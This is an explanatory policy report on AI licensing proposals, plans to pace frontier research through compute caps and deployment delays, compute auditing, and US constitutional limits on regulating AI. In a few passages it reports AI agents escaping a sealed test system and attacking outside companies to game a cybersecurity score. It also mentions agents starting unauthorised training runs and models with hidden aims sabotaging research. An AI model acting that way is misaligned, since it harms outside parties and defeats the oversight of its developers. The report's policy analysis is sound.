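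People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Under their outline, companies could also face a "corporate death penalty". Wilkins adds that individual employees could be banned from the industry for ten years. These penalties are much harsher than those for an ordinary breach of product-safety law, and they apply to reckless violations as well as deliberate ones.

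The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders argues that a mandatory pause would hold companies to their own promises. Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each said they would stop or delay development if their technology got ahead of their safeguards, but the senator's office says none of them has taken meaningful steps to honour that commitment. Some staff at leading AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, support the bill. The Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, praised the sponsors but asked for "a more measured approach" and did not endorse the ban.

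Congress has not passed the bill, and Cappelletti thought it unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled both houses. Democrats take over in January 2027, but unfinished bills lapse when the current Congress ends, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce theirs. President Trump, who describes AI as a race that America must win, could then veto it. In November Casar also suggested a "skinny bill" to stop recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI, and thought some Republicans might support it. The current bill mentions recursive self-improvement once, without defining it. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported that lawmakers in Britain have also proposed a ban on superintelligence.

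### Testing without a licence

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, have proposed a milder rule. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938, would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy within 90 days. Developers of advanced systems would have to take part and hand over information, including details of training and model architecture. Anyone who released an advanced system without complying would pay at least $1 million a day, according to the bill's text on Congress.wiki. The bill requires testing but sets no standard that a model must meet, so it falls short of a true licence. The department would also have to plan a permanent system of oversight, which could become a licensing system.

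The programme would look for signs that a model could escape control, help an enemy build weapons or scheme against its users. It would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and CongressDocket says the energy secretary could change this definition only with Congress's approval. Anthropic says most of its 2026 Claude models fell below that level, so the programme would have missed them. The Sanders bill starts at a tenth of that level and would let the new department adjust it. Any such threshold becomes less meaningful as training methods improve, but an official can update it much faster than Congress can.

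S. 2938 has made little progress. The Senate sent it to the Commerce Committee in September 2025, and Legisletter's tracking page, *S. 2938*, showed no floor debate as of June 2026. It too will lapse in January unless Congress acts first.

A further proposal would rely more on private checks, which makes it closer to a financial audit than to a drug approval. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), a discussion draft from a Republican and a Democrat in the House, would give a legal basis to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body. The draft defines "frontier AI frameworks", in which large developers set out how they manage catastrophic risks, and "independent verification organizations" outside government.

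The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, exempts models and systems developed and used solely for scientific research and development, as well as research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, apart from tests in real-world conditions. Once a company puts a general-purpose model on the market, the Act presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Since August 2025, the company has had to notify the European Commission of such a model, test it, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. The company does not need permission to train or release the model.

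The European approach protects universities well, but a company that trained a very powerful model and used it only for its own research might also escape most of the Act's duties. This is the case that worries people who fear recursive self-improvement. An exemption for small models would protect most academic work without creating that gap, although it would not help academics who need large ones.

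### How the United States came to have an informal licence

While Congress considered these bills, the executive branch gained some of the powers of a licensing authority. In June 2026 an executive order called for a "voluntary framework" under which companies would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it did not create a licensing requirement. On June 12, however, the Commerce Department sent the export-control letter that led Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable. OpenAI then limited the initial release of its model GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

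Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice. Companies now know that the government can force them to withdraw a model, so they have a strong reason to agree to a "voluntary" request. The department lifted its restrictions on Anthropic within 18 days of imposing them, whereas a bill like Sanders's might need years to set up a department.

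But companies do not know what they have to show, whereas the FDA publishes the kinds of evidence it expects and its applicants can challenge a refusal. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about its framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). The public therefore cannot tell whether officials hold models back because of test results, foreign policy or a dislike of the company. Export law also restricts only access by foreigners, so it gives the government no clear way to stop an American company from training a dangerous model or using it with American staff.

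The four arrangements stood as follows in early December 2026:

| Rule | Models covered | What the developer must do | Treatment of research | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | 10²⁵ operations or more, plus any system with a precursor trait | Submit plans before development and get approval before release | No exemption in the sponsors' outline | Introduced, not passed |
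| S. 2938 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Take part in federal tests before release | No ban on training | In committee when last recorded |
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models, with extra duties above 10²⁵ operations | Notify, test and report, without prior approval | Exempt | In force |
| US practice | Models that officials select | Give early access and agree to requests | No published rule | Continuing, though the June restrictions on Anthropic have ended |

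### What might licensing cost?

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank that receives money from technology companies, objects that licensing would deprive society of benefits. While a better model waits for approval, nobody can use it to develop medicines or improve public services. The history of drug regulation offers evidence on both sides. In the early 1960s an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, refused to approve the sedative thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children in other countries. Congress then tightened the law, and the economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the stricter rules had more than halved the number of new drugs. Patients who might have benefited from the missing drugs could not know what they had lost, so they put little pressure on the regulator.

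The loss from delaying AI would depend on which models had to wait. A pause on larger models would still let hospitals and laboratories find new uses for the ones they already have, which many organisations have barely begun to do. A literal ban on the precursor traits would cause a far greater loss, because it could take existing models away. People who think superintelligence might kill everyone will accept a long delay for even a small reduction in that risk, while those who consider the danger remote will see the delay mostly as a harm to patients.

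The criminal penalties make vague definitions more troubling, because a developer that cannot tell in advance whether a model will be able to "greatly accelerate" AI research cannot tell whether training it would be a crime. The word "reckless" provides some protection. American criminal law generally treats people as reckless only if they consciously disregard a serious risk, so an engineer surprised by a new ability would have a defence, but not one who saw the ability in tests and carried on. A licensing law could protect developers better by requiring the department to publish the tests that decide whether a trait is present, and by punishing only developers who skipped the tests or ignored the results. American courts might still strike down parts of such a law as limits on free speech.

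Licensing can also entrench the companies it is meant to restrain. Much of the cost of an application is the same for a small company as for a large one, and regulators often depend on the industry for expertise. The FAA, for example, let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have called for more government oversight, which makes some people suspect that they want protection from competitors. Supporters can reply that a compute threshold spares small companies, and that few newcomers could afford a frontier training run anyway. The Sanders bill is also unlikely to please the leading companies, since it would stop their most important projects. But a pause could also preserve their position, because they might go on selling the models they had already built while a challenger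 could not train one to compete with them.

Regulators may be too slow. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission began reviewing NuScale's small reactor design in 2017 and finished certifying it in January 2023, whereas AI companies replace their leading models within months. A queue of applications delays safe models as much as dangerous ones, which is a drawback even for a government that wants to slow development. A deadline like the FDA's 30 days would prevent endless waiting, but an understaffed agency would then let models through unexamined. A regulator could instead approve a company's testing and security methods, and inspect a new model only if it was much more advanced than the last. Developers in countries that do not require a licence would face no delay, which is why some people in the technology industry told Casar that they opposed a pause without an international agreement.

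### Should governments regulate uses instead?

Many critics would leave development alone and regulate what people do with AI. They argue, as Curl and Rozenshtein do, that officials can judge a harm better when they know how somebody is using the model. A medical regulator can ask how often a diagnostic system misses tumours, compare it with doctors, and require a doctor to confirm its results. A bank regulator can ask different questions about a system that approves loans. Each agency already understands its own field, so the government would not need a new department to judge general intelligence. Researchers could build whatever they liked, and a mistaken rule would affect one use of AI instead of all of them.

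This argument is strong where a known organisation uses AI for a known purpose, but much weaker for users who hide, because a criminal who wants help with a biological weapon will not apply for permission. A release licence could at least require the developer to build in safeguards before such people got access. Rules on use also do little about a model that causes harm without any malicious user, for instance by copying itself to computers outside the company testing it.

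Recursive self-improvement blurs the distinction between regulating development and regulating use. If the danger is that a company will use AI to build better AI, development is the harmful use, and a rule on uses would have to restrict it. Casar's "skinny bill" might do this. It could allow companies to build powerful models and sell them to customers, but forbid them to use those models for their own research without human direction. Such a rule would be narrower than requiring a licence for every large model, but regulators would have to monitor work inside the companies.

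In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) would give priority to reforming institutions and making society more resilient. They consider AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. They call resilience the most neglected defence against the risks of AI. It could mean fixing software flaws before attackers find them, or preparing hospitals for an epidemic. Such measures help no matter who built a dangerous model or where, whereas a licence restrains only developers within the regulator's reach.

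*Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) takes the opposite view. Andrea Miotti, who leads the campaign group ControlAI, wants governments to prohibit superintelligence now instead of waiting for "another warning shot". Resilience works against harms from which society can recover and learn, but it would be of little use against a system that could disempower humanity. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but they do not assume that this would lead to superintelligence. If they are right, a licensing department would take money and expert staff away from more useful work, whereas if Miotti is right, better institutions would not be ready in time. A government that was unsure could begin with resilience and compulsory testing, which are useful in both cases, and use the test results to decide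 whether it needed the power to refuse a licence.

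## Could the pace of work inside AI companies be limited?

A licence that applies only at public release leaves a company free to test a model and use it in its own work for months before a regulator sees it, and the model could do harm in that time. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken out of a sealed test system, got online and attacked at least two outside companies to get a better score on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

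Internal use of AI also seems to be speeding up research. METR studied Anthropic for 11 weeks between August and October and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. Tadepalli puts AI's share below half, because a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more compute for experiments. A limit on research compute would slow the work in either case, since AI agents also need chips.

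### What the companies' employees asked for

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter published on July 28 by employees of leading AI companies, asks the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. It does not call for an immediate slowdown. It argues that society may need more time, but that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody has the tools to slow everyone at once.

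The letter had 1,134 signatures that day, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy saved by akrolsmir (2026). Its website later showed 1,171. The signatories included Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. Such senior support makes the worry harder to dismiss as an outsider's, but the letter does not commit any of their companies to a limit.

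### Four ways to set a limit

Eight days later, the AI Futures Project published four options for American law in *How to pace the US frontier*. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) call the options tentative and say they spent "the better part of a week" on them.

| Option | Example of the rule | What auditors would have to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Companies spend 100% of their compute on running models for outside customers | Whether any research or training continues |
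| Minimum shares of compute | At least 70% for outside customers and 25% for published safety work | What each group of chips is doing |
| Older models for research | Companies may use a model for AI research only nine months after it finished training | Which model did which work |
| Limit on risk | Each company causes less than a 1% existential risk per month | How dangerous the company's work is |

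Lifland and colleagues would start with the pause, which is the easiest option to enforce, and replace it with the second or third option once officials could run something more precise. They thought the risk limit would be best if a government could run it well, because it would give companies a reason to be cautious. For example, a company might adopt a safer design that needed ten times as much compute if this let it continue with more advanced work.

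The 1% figure is only an illustration, and not a cautious one. A company that stayed at the limit for a year would run a risk of about 11% (1 − 0.99¹²). If five companies did the same and their risks were independent, the combined risk would be about 45%.

### A company with 100,000 chips

Suppose the second option applies to a company with 100,000 equivalent chips. It must use 70,000 to serve customers and 25,000 for safety research whose code and results it publishes. That leaves 5,000 for unpublished research on capabilities.

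Larsen and Dean give an example of a company that uses 64% of its compute for capability research and 19% for customers. Cutting that 64% to 5% would take away about 92% of the chips used for capability research. In the simple model of software progress that Tadepalli uses, progress would slow to about 32% of its former rate ((5/64)^0.45) if research labour stayed the same. But AI agents running on the same chips now do some of that labour, so progress would probably slow further.

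The company would still have several ways to recover lost ground:

- **Buy more chips.** The rule limits a share, not a total. With 1.28 million chips, the company would again have 64,000 for capability research.
- **Learn from customers.** Models that serve customers produce conversations, and the company could train on them.
- **Move the research elsewhere.** It could rent chips through another firm, or sell access to a friendly start-up that did AI research and shared the results.
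- **Rename the research.** Engineers could describe work on a better training method as safety work.

The August proposal deals with the last of these by requiring publication, so auditors would not have to decide what counts as safety. If the company used its 25,000 safety chips to find a better training method, its rivals could read about it. This removes much of the incentive to do so, though perhaps not for a company that could apply a published idea faster than anyone else. It also would not stop the industry as a whole from advancing.

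In November Larsen and Dean proposed a successor to this option that would cap capability research directly, at 15% or 20% of compute. They estimate very roughly that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" (runaway self-improvement by AI) by a year. They consider a year's delay too little by itself and would use the time to prepare a more durable agreement.

### How would an auditor know?

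The November proposal is mostly about tracking how a company uses its compute. The company would log every job on its chips, with the person or program responsible, the type of chip and the hours used. For research jobs, the log would also hold the code and data, and a link to any AI agent that started the job. AI classifiers and human reviewers would sort the jobs into capability research and everything else. The company would publish the totals about every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them. The logs might also help a company catch its own agents misusing compute, for instance by starting training runs without permission. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) recommends tools that detect such misuse.

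Each disclosure would describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that the company had classed as something other than capability research, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. If a tenth of the compute used by projects in this class went to capability research, the sample would have about a 96% chance of including at least one capability project (1 − 0.9³⁰). If only a fiftieth did, the chance would be about 45% for each disclosure, so such a project would probably appear within a few disclosures. But the sample helps only if somebody can recognise capability research from the company's own description of the project.

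With further checks, Larsen and Dean think auditors could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to mislead them. If that means 6% of all compute, the error in the example would be 6,000 chips, which is more than the company's whole allowance of 5,000. A company could double its secret research without anyone being sure it had cheated. The same error would matter less under a 15% cap, so a strict limit needs much better auditing than a loose one.

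Chips missing from a company's compute accounts are the larger danger. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly every pacing rule needs such accounts, even rules that don't mention compute, because a company could break any of them on chips that nobody monitors.

### Making researchers wait for the newest model

The nine-month rule would let a company train and sell the best model it could, but its own researchers would have to use older models. The company could not immediately use each new model to help build the next one. People would also have nine months to study a model before it could influence its successors. That time is valuable because a model with hidden aims might sabotage research or train the next model to have the same aims.

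Amodei suggested a shorter wait, of perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a company could use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). An agency could lengthen the wait. He wrote in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), that AI's growing ability to build its successors and the July hacking incident had convinced him that companies must slow down, but he rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable.

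Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day wait, and it delayed one pretraining run by six weeks. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate the effects of these measures and of a longer wait. A wait of 60 to 90 days, applied to every improvement from January 2027, would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and AI that could do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. The 14-day wait would delay the same milestones by about two and four weeks. Postponing the training run would cause a delay of only two or three days, since Anthropic's other research continued. These are middle estimates from very wide ranges, but it is plausible that delaying one training run is a much weaker measure than a rule that applies to each new model.

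A reader of the AI Futures Project's August proposal objected that nobody could say when training ends, and that abilities would build up without real-world experience of how the models behave. One way to address the first objection is to start the wait at the last change to a model's weights, as a California bill, SB 27, would do. The second applies less to a rule that still lets customers use the new model. Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27 in December 2026, and it combines such a wait with a cap on research compute from April 2027. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, who support the bill and have advised one of its sponsoring groups, write in *Analyzing SB 27* (2026) that it covers developers that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in a year and trained a model with more than 10²⁵ operations.

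Combining a cap on R&D compute with a waiting period makes sense because the two measures work at different speeds. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) expect a cap to slow research immediately and a waiting period to have a larger effect in the long run. They slightly prefer the cap if a government can adopt only one.

### Can officials measure what they want to limit?

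Any cap on capability research needs a rule for safety work that also makes AI more capable. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, would count unclear cases as capability research, because they consider it worse to miss work that speeds up AI than to restrict some that doesn't. Some useful safety research would then have to compete for the chips allowed under the cap. Their proposal would also largely exempt activities that use little compute, which keeps the rule simple but leaves many small experiments unrestricted, including some that lead to important new methods.

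*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), by the Texas A&M economist Li Gan, models a regulator who can take compute for safety research from customers instead of from capability research. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, taking compute from customers, mostly early on, reduces it to 51%. If the chance is 25%, it falls to 14%. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capability research lowered the risk by at most one more percentage point. On those assumptions, guaranteeing customers a large share of compute would protect the wrong use of it. But the result depends on an assumption about how quickly safety research reduces the danger, which nobody knows. Gan also finds that committing to a fixed share in advance loses little only if safety work does not also advance capability.

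Capability is difficult to measure. Under the second option, officials would adjust the shares according to how quickly models improved on an index of test scores. A company that wanted looser limits could submit a weakened model to make its progress look slow. Private tests and outside access to internal models would make this harder, but measurement is uncertain even when a company cooperates. METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. An official might leave the limits alone at the lower figure but would tighten them sharply at the higher one. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warns that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure.

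Estimates of risk involve even more judgement. METR saw a private version of Anthropic's August risk report and agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. But in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that the models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. If two well-informed groups can differ over a threshold that one of them wrote, they would probably not agree on whether a month's work carried a 0.5% or a 2% risk of human extinction. Lifland and colleagues acknowledged in August that this subjectivity would make a risk limit vulnerable to incompetent or malicious officials, and the AI Futures Project now argues against pacing work by estimated risk for the present.

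### Who would enforce the limits?

Auditors can check only what companies let them see, and for now that access is voluntary. Anthropic has given outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, and Amodei wants the law to require this of every frontier company. One of the AI Futures Project's readers pointed out that a company could cooperate while the findings did it little harm, then withdraw when an audit threatened its training plans. Another replied that bank examiners have a legal right of entry for this reason. The right to publish also matters. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions on the acceleration of research but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

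Other readers distrusted the government more than the companies. One feared that security agencies would use control of AI to restrict individual rights. A fixed share of compute gives officials less discretion than a risk limit does, so it should be harder to use against a company they dislike. Somebody must still set the share and decide what counts as research, however. Another reader expected an enforceable rule to take four to six years, by which time AI might already have automated its own research. A third replied that Congress has passed emergency laws within days. Both are possible, but a law written in days would need a workable mechanism prepared beforehand. Leicht, who thinks many of the current mechanisms are flawed, similarly argues that policymakers will adopt a bad version if nobody develops a better one in time.

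IFP would keep the limits in reserve, because slower progress could also delay economic growth and new medicines. It proposes that officials decide in advance which kinds of automated research would pose severe risks. If a company crossed one of those thresholds, the government would give it incentives to move resources to other work, such as running existing models for customers and building applications. This avoids an unnecessary slowdown, but it depends on recognising in time that a company has crossed a threshold. A fixed cap would already be in force if the tests missed it.

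## Would American courts uphold limits on AI research and development?

Companies and researchers could challenge any of these restrictions in court. Their best argument would often be that the restriction violates the First Amendment, which forbids Congress to make laws "abridging the freedom of speech". If an agency imposed the restriction, they could also argue that Congress never gave it the power to do so.

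Alex Mark (for the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative) and Aaron Scher (for MIRI) examined both arguments in their September 2025 paper to help legislators draft restrictions that would survive in court. They expect that a law to license AI models would probably survive, while a law to classify AI research would face a much harder test.

### Bans on speech before it happens

A prior restraint is a government action that blocks speech before it occurs rather than punishing it afterwards. American courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop two newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of American decisions about Vietnam.

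A classic prior restraint forbids a publication outright, usually through a court order. An administrative prior restraint requires the speaker to get a licence before publishing. Courts can accept a licensing scheme if it has the safeguards that the Supreme Court set out in a 1965 case about film censorship. Officials must follow clear standards and decide promptly, and the government must justify any refusal, which a court must be able to review.

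In general, the more directly a rule restricts speech, the more the government has to prove:

| Rule | What the government has to show |
|---|---|
| An order not to publish a training method | Publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage |
| A licence that depends on what a model may say | The rule is narrowly designed to serve a compelling interest ("strict scrutiny") |
| A licence that restricts speech without regard to its content | The rule is substantially related to an important interest ("intermediate scrutiny") |
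| An ordinary economic rule, such as a limit on buying chips | The rule is rationally related to a legitimate interest |

Classifying a piece of research does not by itself stop anyone from publishing it. The Pentagon Papers were classified, and the government still had to ask a court to block their publication. The government could instead prosecute a researcher after publication, but it rarely prosecutes people for leaking secrets, partly because a trial may reveal more of them. Prosecution would also come too late to contain a training method that thousands of people had already downloaded.

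The "direct, immediate, and irreparable" test comes from a separate opinion by Justice Potter Stewart, which only Justice Byron White joined, although Mark and Scher attribute it to the Supreme Court as a whole. Justice William Brennan proposed a stricter test, under which publication would have to cause harm comparable to endangering a troop ship already at sea. Lower courts have used Stewart's wording, but the Supreme Court could still choose another.

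Under any of these wordings, a government would struggle to suppress a paper on an optimiser that makes training 30% cheaper, because any harm would depend on what other people built with it. Mark and Scher concede that no clear precedent allows a prior restraint because of a speculative risk, even a risk to human existence. They also wrote that nobody had yet demonstrated AI's destructive power. The July 2026 attacks by OpenAI's agents have since given the government more evidence, but what one system did is weak evidence of the effect of publishing a paper.

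### The hydrogen bomb article

*United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979) is the only case in which an American court has ruled directly on an order against publishing "born classified" research. In February 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine, sent the Department of Energy an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works and asked officials to check the technical details. The department replied that the article contained Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite it. The magazine refused, saying all the information was already public. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin ordered the magazine not to publish the technical parts.

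Judge Robert Warren thought the article could help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and get a hydrogen bomb sooner. Twenty-six years after the first American test, only five countries had one. He did not think the article would let just anybody make the weapon. "One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement," he wrote. He reasoned that wrongly stopping the article would seriously infringe a cherished right, but that somebody could correct that error later, whereas wrongly allowing it might help to cause a nuclear war. He also saw no reason why the public needed the technical details to debate nuclear policy.

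This reasoning would be very useful to a government defending secrecy in AI research. Warren accepted that saving a foreign country some time could be an irreparable harm, and publishing a new training method would do similar harm. His comparison of the two mistakes also resembles the usual argument for caution about superintelligence. But everybody in the courtroom knew what a hydrogen bomb could do, and Warren could rely on sworn statements from the secretaries of state and defence. In an AI case, judges would hear experts disagree about whether the danger existed.

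The ruling also has little authority. It was a preliminary order by one trial judge, who said that as far as he knew it was the first of its kind in American history, and no higher court reviewed it. *The Progressive* printed the article in November, after the government dropped the case, according to MTSU's encyclopedia entry *United States v. Progressive Inc*. The magazine had planned to run it in its May issue, so the order delayed publication by about six months.

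### What became of the Bernstein ruling

Daniel Bernstein's challenge to export rules on encryption is the leading case on whether computer code is speech. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Bernstein devised an encryption method called Snuffle. (Mark and Scher mistakenly describe it as a tool for finding security flaws.) He explained it in a paper and in less than four printed pages of source code, the form in which people write and read programs. The State Department told him he needed an arms-export licence to publish either, though it later dropped this requirement for the paper. The code lacked a component and could not encrypt anything alone, so Bernstein clearly meant it to explain an idea.

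Bernstein sued in 1995 and won in the trial court. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit agreed with him by two votes to one in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999). The majority held that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. It also found that the export licensing system had almost none of the necessary safeguards. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. They could refer an application to the president, who had no deadline, and no court could review the final decision. The dissenting judge replied that source code is mainly a tool for controlling a computer, and that most people who obtain encryption code want to use it rather than discuss it.

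The government asked for a rehearing, and in September 1999 a majority of the court's judges voted for one. Their order, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* (1999), withdrew the earlier opinion. The government loosened its rules before the rehearing, and the court sent the case back to the trial judge in April 2000, according to Clearinghouse's case history, *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. Bernstein continued to object to the new rules. At a hearing in 2002, a government lawyer said officials did not want researchers to email them about every change to an algorithm, according to Bernstein's *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold* (2003). Relying on such assurances, the judge dismissed the case in 2003 without deciding whether the new rules were constitutional.

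Mark and Scher acknowledge that the 1999 opinion does not bind other courts, but they attribute this to the government withdrawing the case. The Ninth Circuit majority expressed no opinion on object code, the machine-readable form of a program, but Mark and Scher say the court refused to treat it as speech. The difference matters because they compare model weights to object code when they argue that the First Amendment does not protect weights.

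Two later decisions by other appeals courts, which Mark and Scher also cite, are stronger precedents because neither was withdrawn. *Junger v. Daley* (2000) and *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) both held that the First Amendment protects code as a means of expressing ideas, but that courts may also consider what the code does. In *Corley*, the court upheld an order that stopped a website from posting a program for unlocking DVDs. A government might therefore find it easier to stop researchers from releasing ready-to-run training software than from explaining how it works. The Supreme Court has never settled how the First Amendment applies to code.

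### Algorithms, weights and licences

Mark and Scher expect courts to protect training algorithms as speech because engineers write them in a readable language, discuss them and teach them to students. Academic work would probably get the fullest protection, and commercial research somewhat less. They expect model weights to get no protection, since people do not use trillions of numbers to express ideas to each other.

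The distinction is sensible, but a company could dispute it. Researchers who study the inside of neural networks learn from weights, and releasing weights is one way to share a result. A company could also argue that the weights are inseparable from the text they produce. Mark and Scher think courts will probably protect that text when a person uses a model to express something, although the model would have no rights of its own.

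If they are right, American law gives the most protection to primary research, which a long halt would need to restrict. A government might try to avoid this problem by banning experiments but not publication. A court would be more likely to treat training a network as conduct than as speech, because it is something a researcher does with a machine. But researchers could still publish theories and small results they already had, and companies abroad could test them.

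Courts would be more likely to uphold a licensing requirement for training or releasing a model. Some licence conditions would concern what the model does, such as a test of whether it tries to copy itself to other computers, while others would restrict what it says. If the regulator required a model to refuse requests for instructions on making a biological weapon, a court might well apply strict scrutiny. Governments rarely meet that standard, but the federal government did in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). The Supreme Court let it forbid a charity to teach peaceful conflict resolution to listed terrorist groups, without requiring proof that the groups were about to attack. Mark and Scher think that the danger of AI-assisted biological weapons fits this precedent well, but that some judges may find a loss of control over AI too abstract.

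The government would need only an important interest to justify conditions unrelated to content, and courts have accepted interests as modest as saving energy. Courts have also tended to side with the government in cases about functional software. For example, a judge refused to dismiss charges against an engineer accused of illegally exporting nuclear simulation software, though the engineer argued that code is speech.

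A licensing law would be much more likely to survive a court challenge if it had published tests, deadlines and appeals. The pause in the Sanders bill is more vulnerable because it has no end date, and a licence that nobody can obtain is in effect a ban. The informal American system that began in June 2026 has no published criteria, which is close to the unlimited discretion that troubled the Ninth Circuit in 1999. A company that challenged the informal system would first have to persuade a court that giving people access to a model is a form of speech.

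### Who has the power to make the rule?

A restriction that respects free speech also needs a basis in law. Under the "major questions" doctrine, an agency may settle a matter of great economic or political importance only if Congress has clearly authorized it to. The Supreme Court used this doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) to strike down a plan to move electricity generation away from coal. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), it told judges to stop deferring to an agency's own reading of an unclear law.

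Mark and Scher conclude that no existing agency could license frontier models in general or classify AI research. The FDA can regulate AI in medical devices and the FAA in aircraft, but neither can control the development of a general-purpose model. A president might use the Defense Production Act, as Joe Biden did in a 2023 order on AI that has since been revoked. But that law is meant to secure supplies for national defence, so it is a doubtful basis for stopping companies from making something.

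Even with a clear law from Congress, an agency would need time to write its rules. White House officials can take up to 90 days to review a proposed rule. The public then usually has 30 to 60 days to comment, or up to 180 days if the rule is complex, and the review of the final version can take another 90. These steps could take between seven months and a year, plus the time the agency needs to draft the rule and answer the comments.

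An agency also needs permission to ask ten or more companies or people the same questions. Mark and Scher say this can take up to 208 days, but their total omits a final 60-day review that they list, which would bring it to 268. The agency might have to repeat the process whenever it changed its safety tests. It would also have to support each rule with evidence, since courts strike down rules that are "arbitrary and capricious". If training methods improved while officials were preparing a compute threshold, a company could argue that the threshold was no longer related to danger.

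An agency can act faster by skipping public comment if it has "good cause", and a court accepted this for a 2003 rule that let officials revoke the licences of pilots they considered a security risk. But judges interpret the exception narrowly. During the COVID-19 pandemic, one judge blocked a mask rule for public transport partly because the agency had misused the exception. Mark and Scher want Congress to write exemptions for AI into the law. That would be much quicker, but outsiders would lose their chance to point out mistakes before a rule took effect, and officials who can change the rules at short notice may seem to have too much discretion over speech.

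### Chips, and the European contrast

A rule on chips avoids most of the speech problem because it restricts a product. Mark and Scher place hardware outside the First Amendment. The withdrawn Bernstein opinion similarly treated limits on the flow of scientific ideas as far more serious than limits on encryption products. It also noted that a city could in theory refuse a building permit to a newspaper it disliked, but that a permit law covering every kind of building gives officials few opportunities for censorship.

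A general limit on buying chips would be much like a building permit. The limit would be harder to defend if officials allocated compute according to the ideas each applicant wanted to explore. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on paper and ink, which are ordinary goods like chips, because the tax singled out the press and fell mostly on a few large newspapers. Chip rules also have an advantage in administrative law because Congress has already authorised export controls, but a cap on the chips that American companies use at home would probably need a new law.

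Article 13 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights says that scientific research "shall be free of constraint". But Article 52 allows limits on Charter rights if they are provided for by law, leave the essence of the right intact, and are necessary and proportionate to a legitimate aim. A European court would therefore weigh the harm to research against the danger, without the strong American presumption against stopping a publication in advance. A narrow ban on publishing a dangerous method might have a better chance there than in an American court, although a ban on a whole field of research could still fail as disproportionate.

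### A lawsuit that asks for a halt

Courts could also impose a restriction that no legislature has passed. On November 12, 2026, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco Superior Court. Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models, according to the Associated Press report *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026). Their complaint cites cyberattacks by AI systems and the companies' own warnings that the technology could someday destroy humanity.

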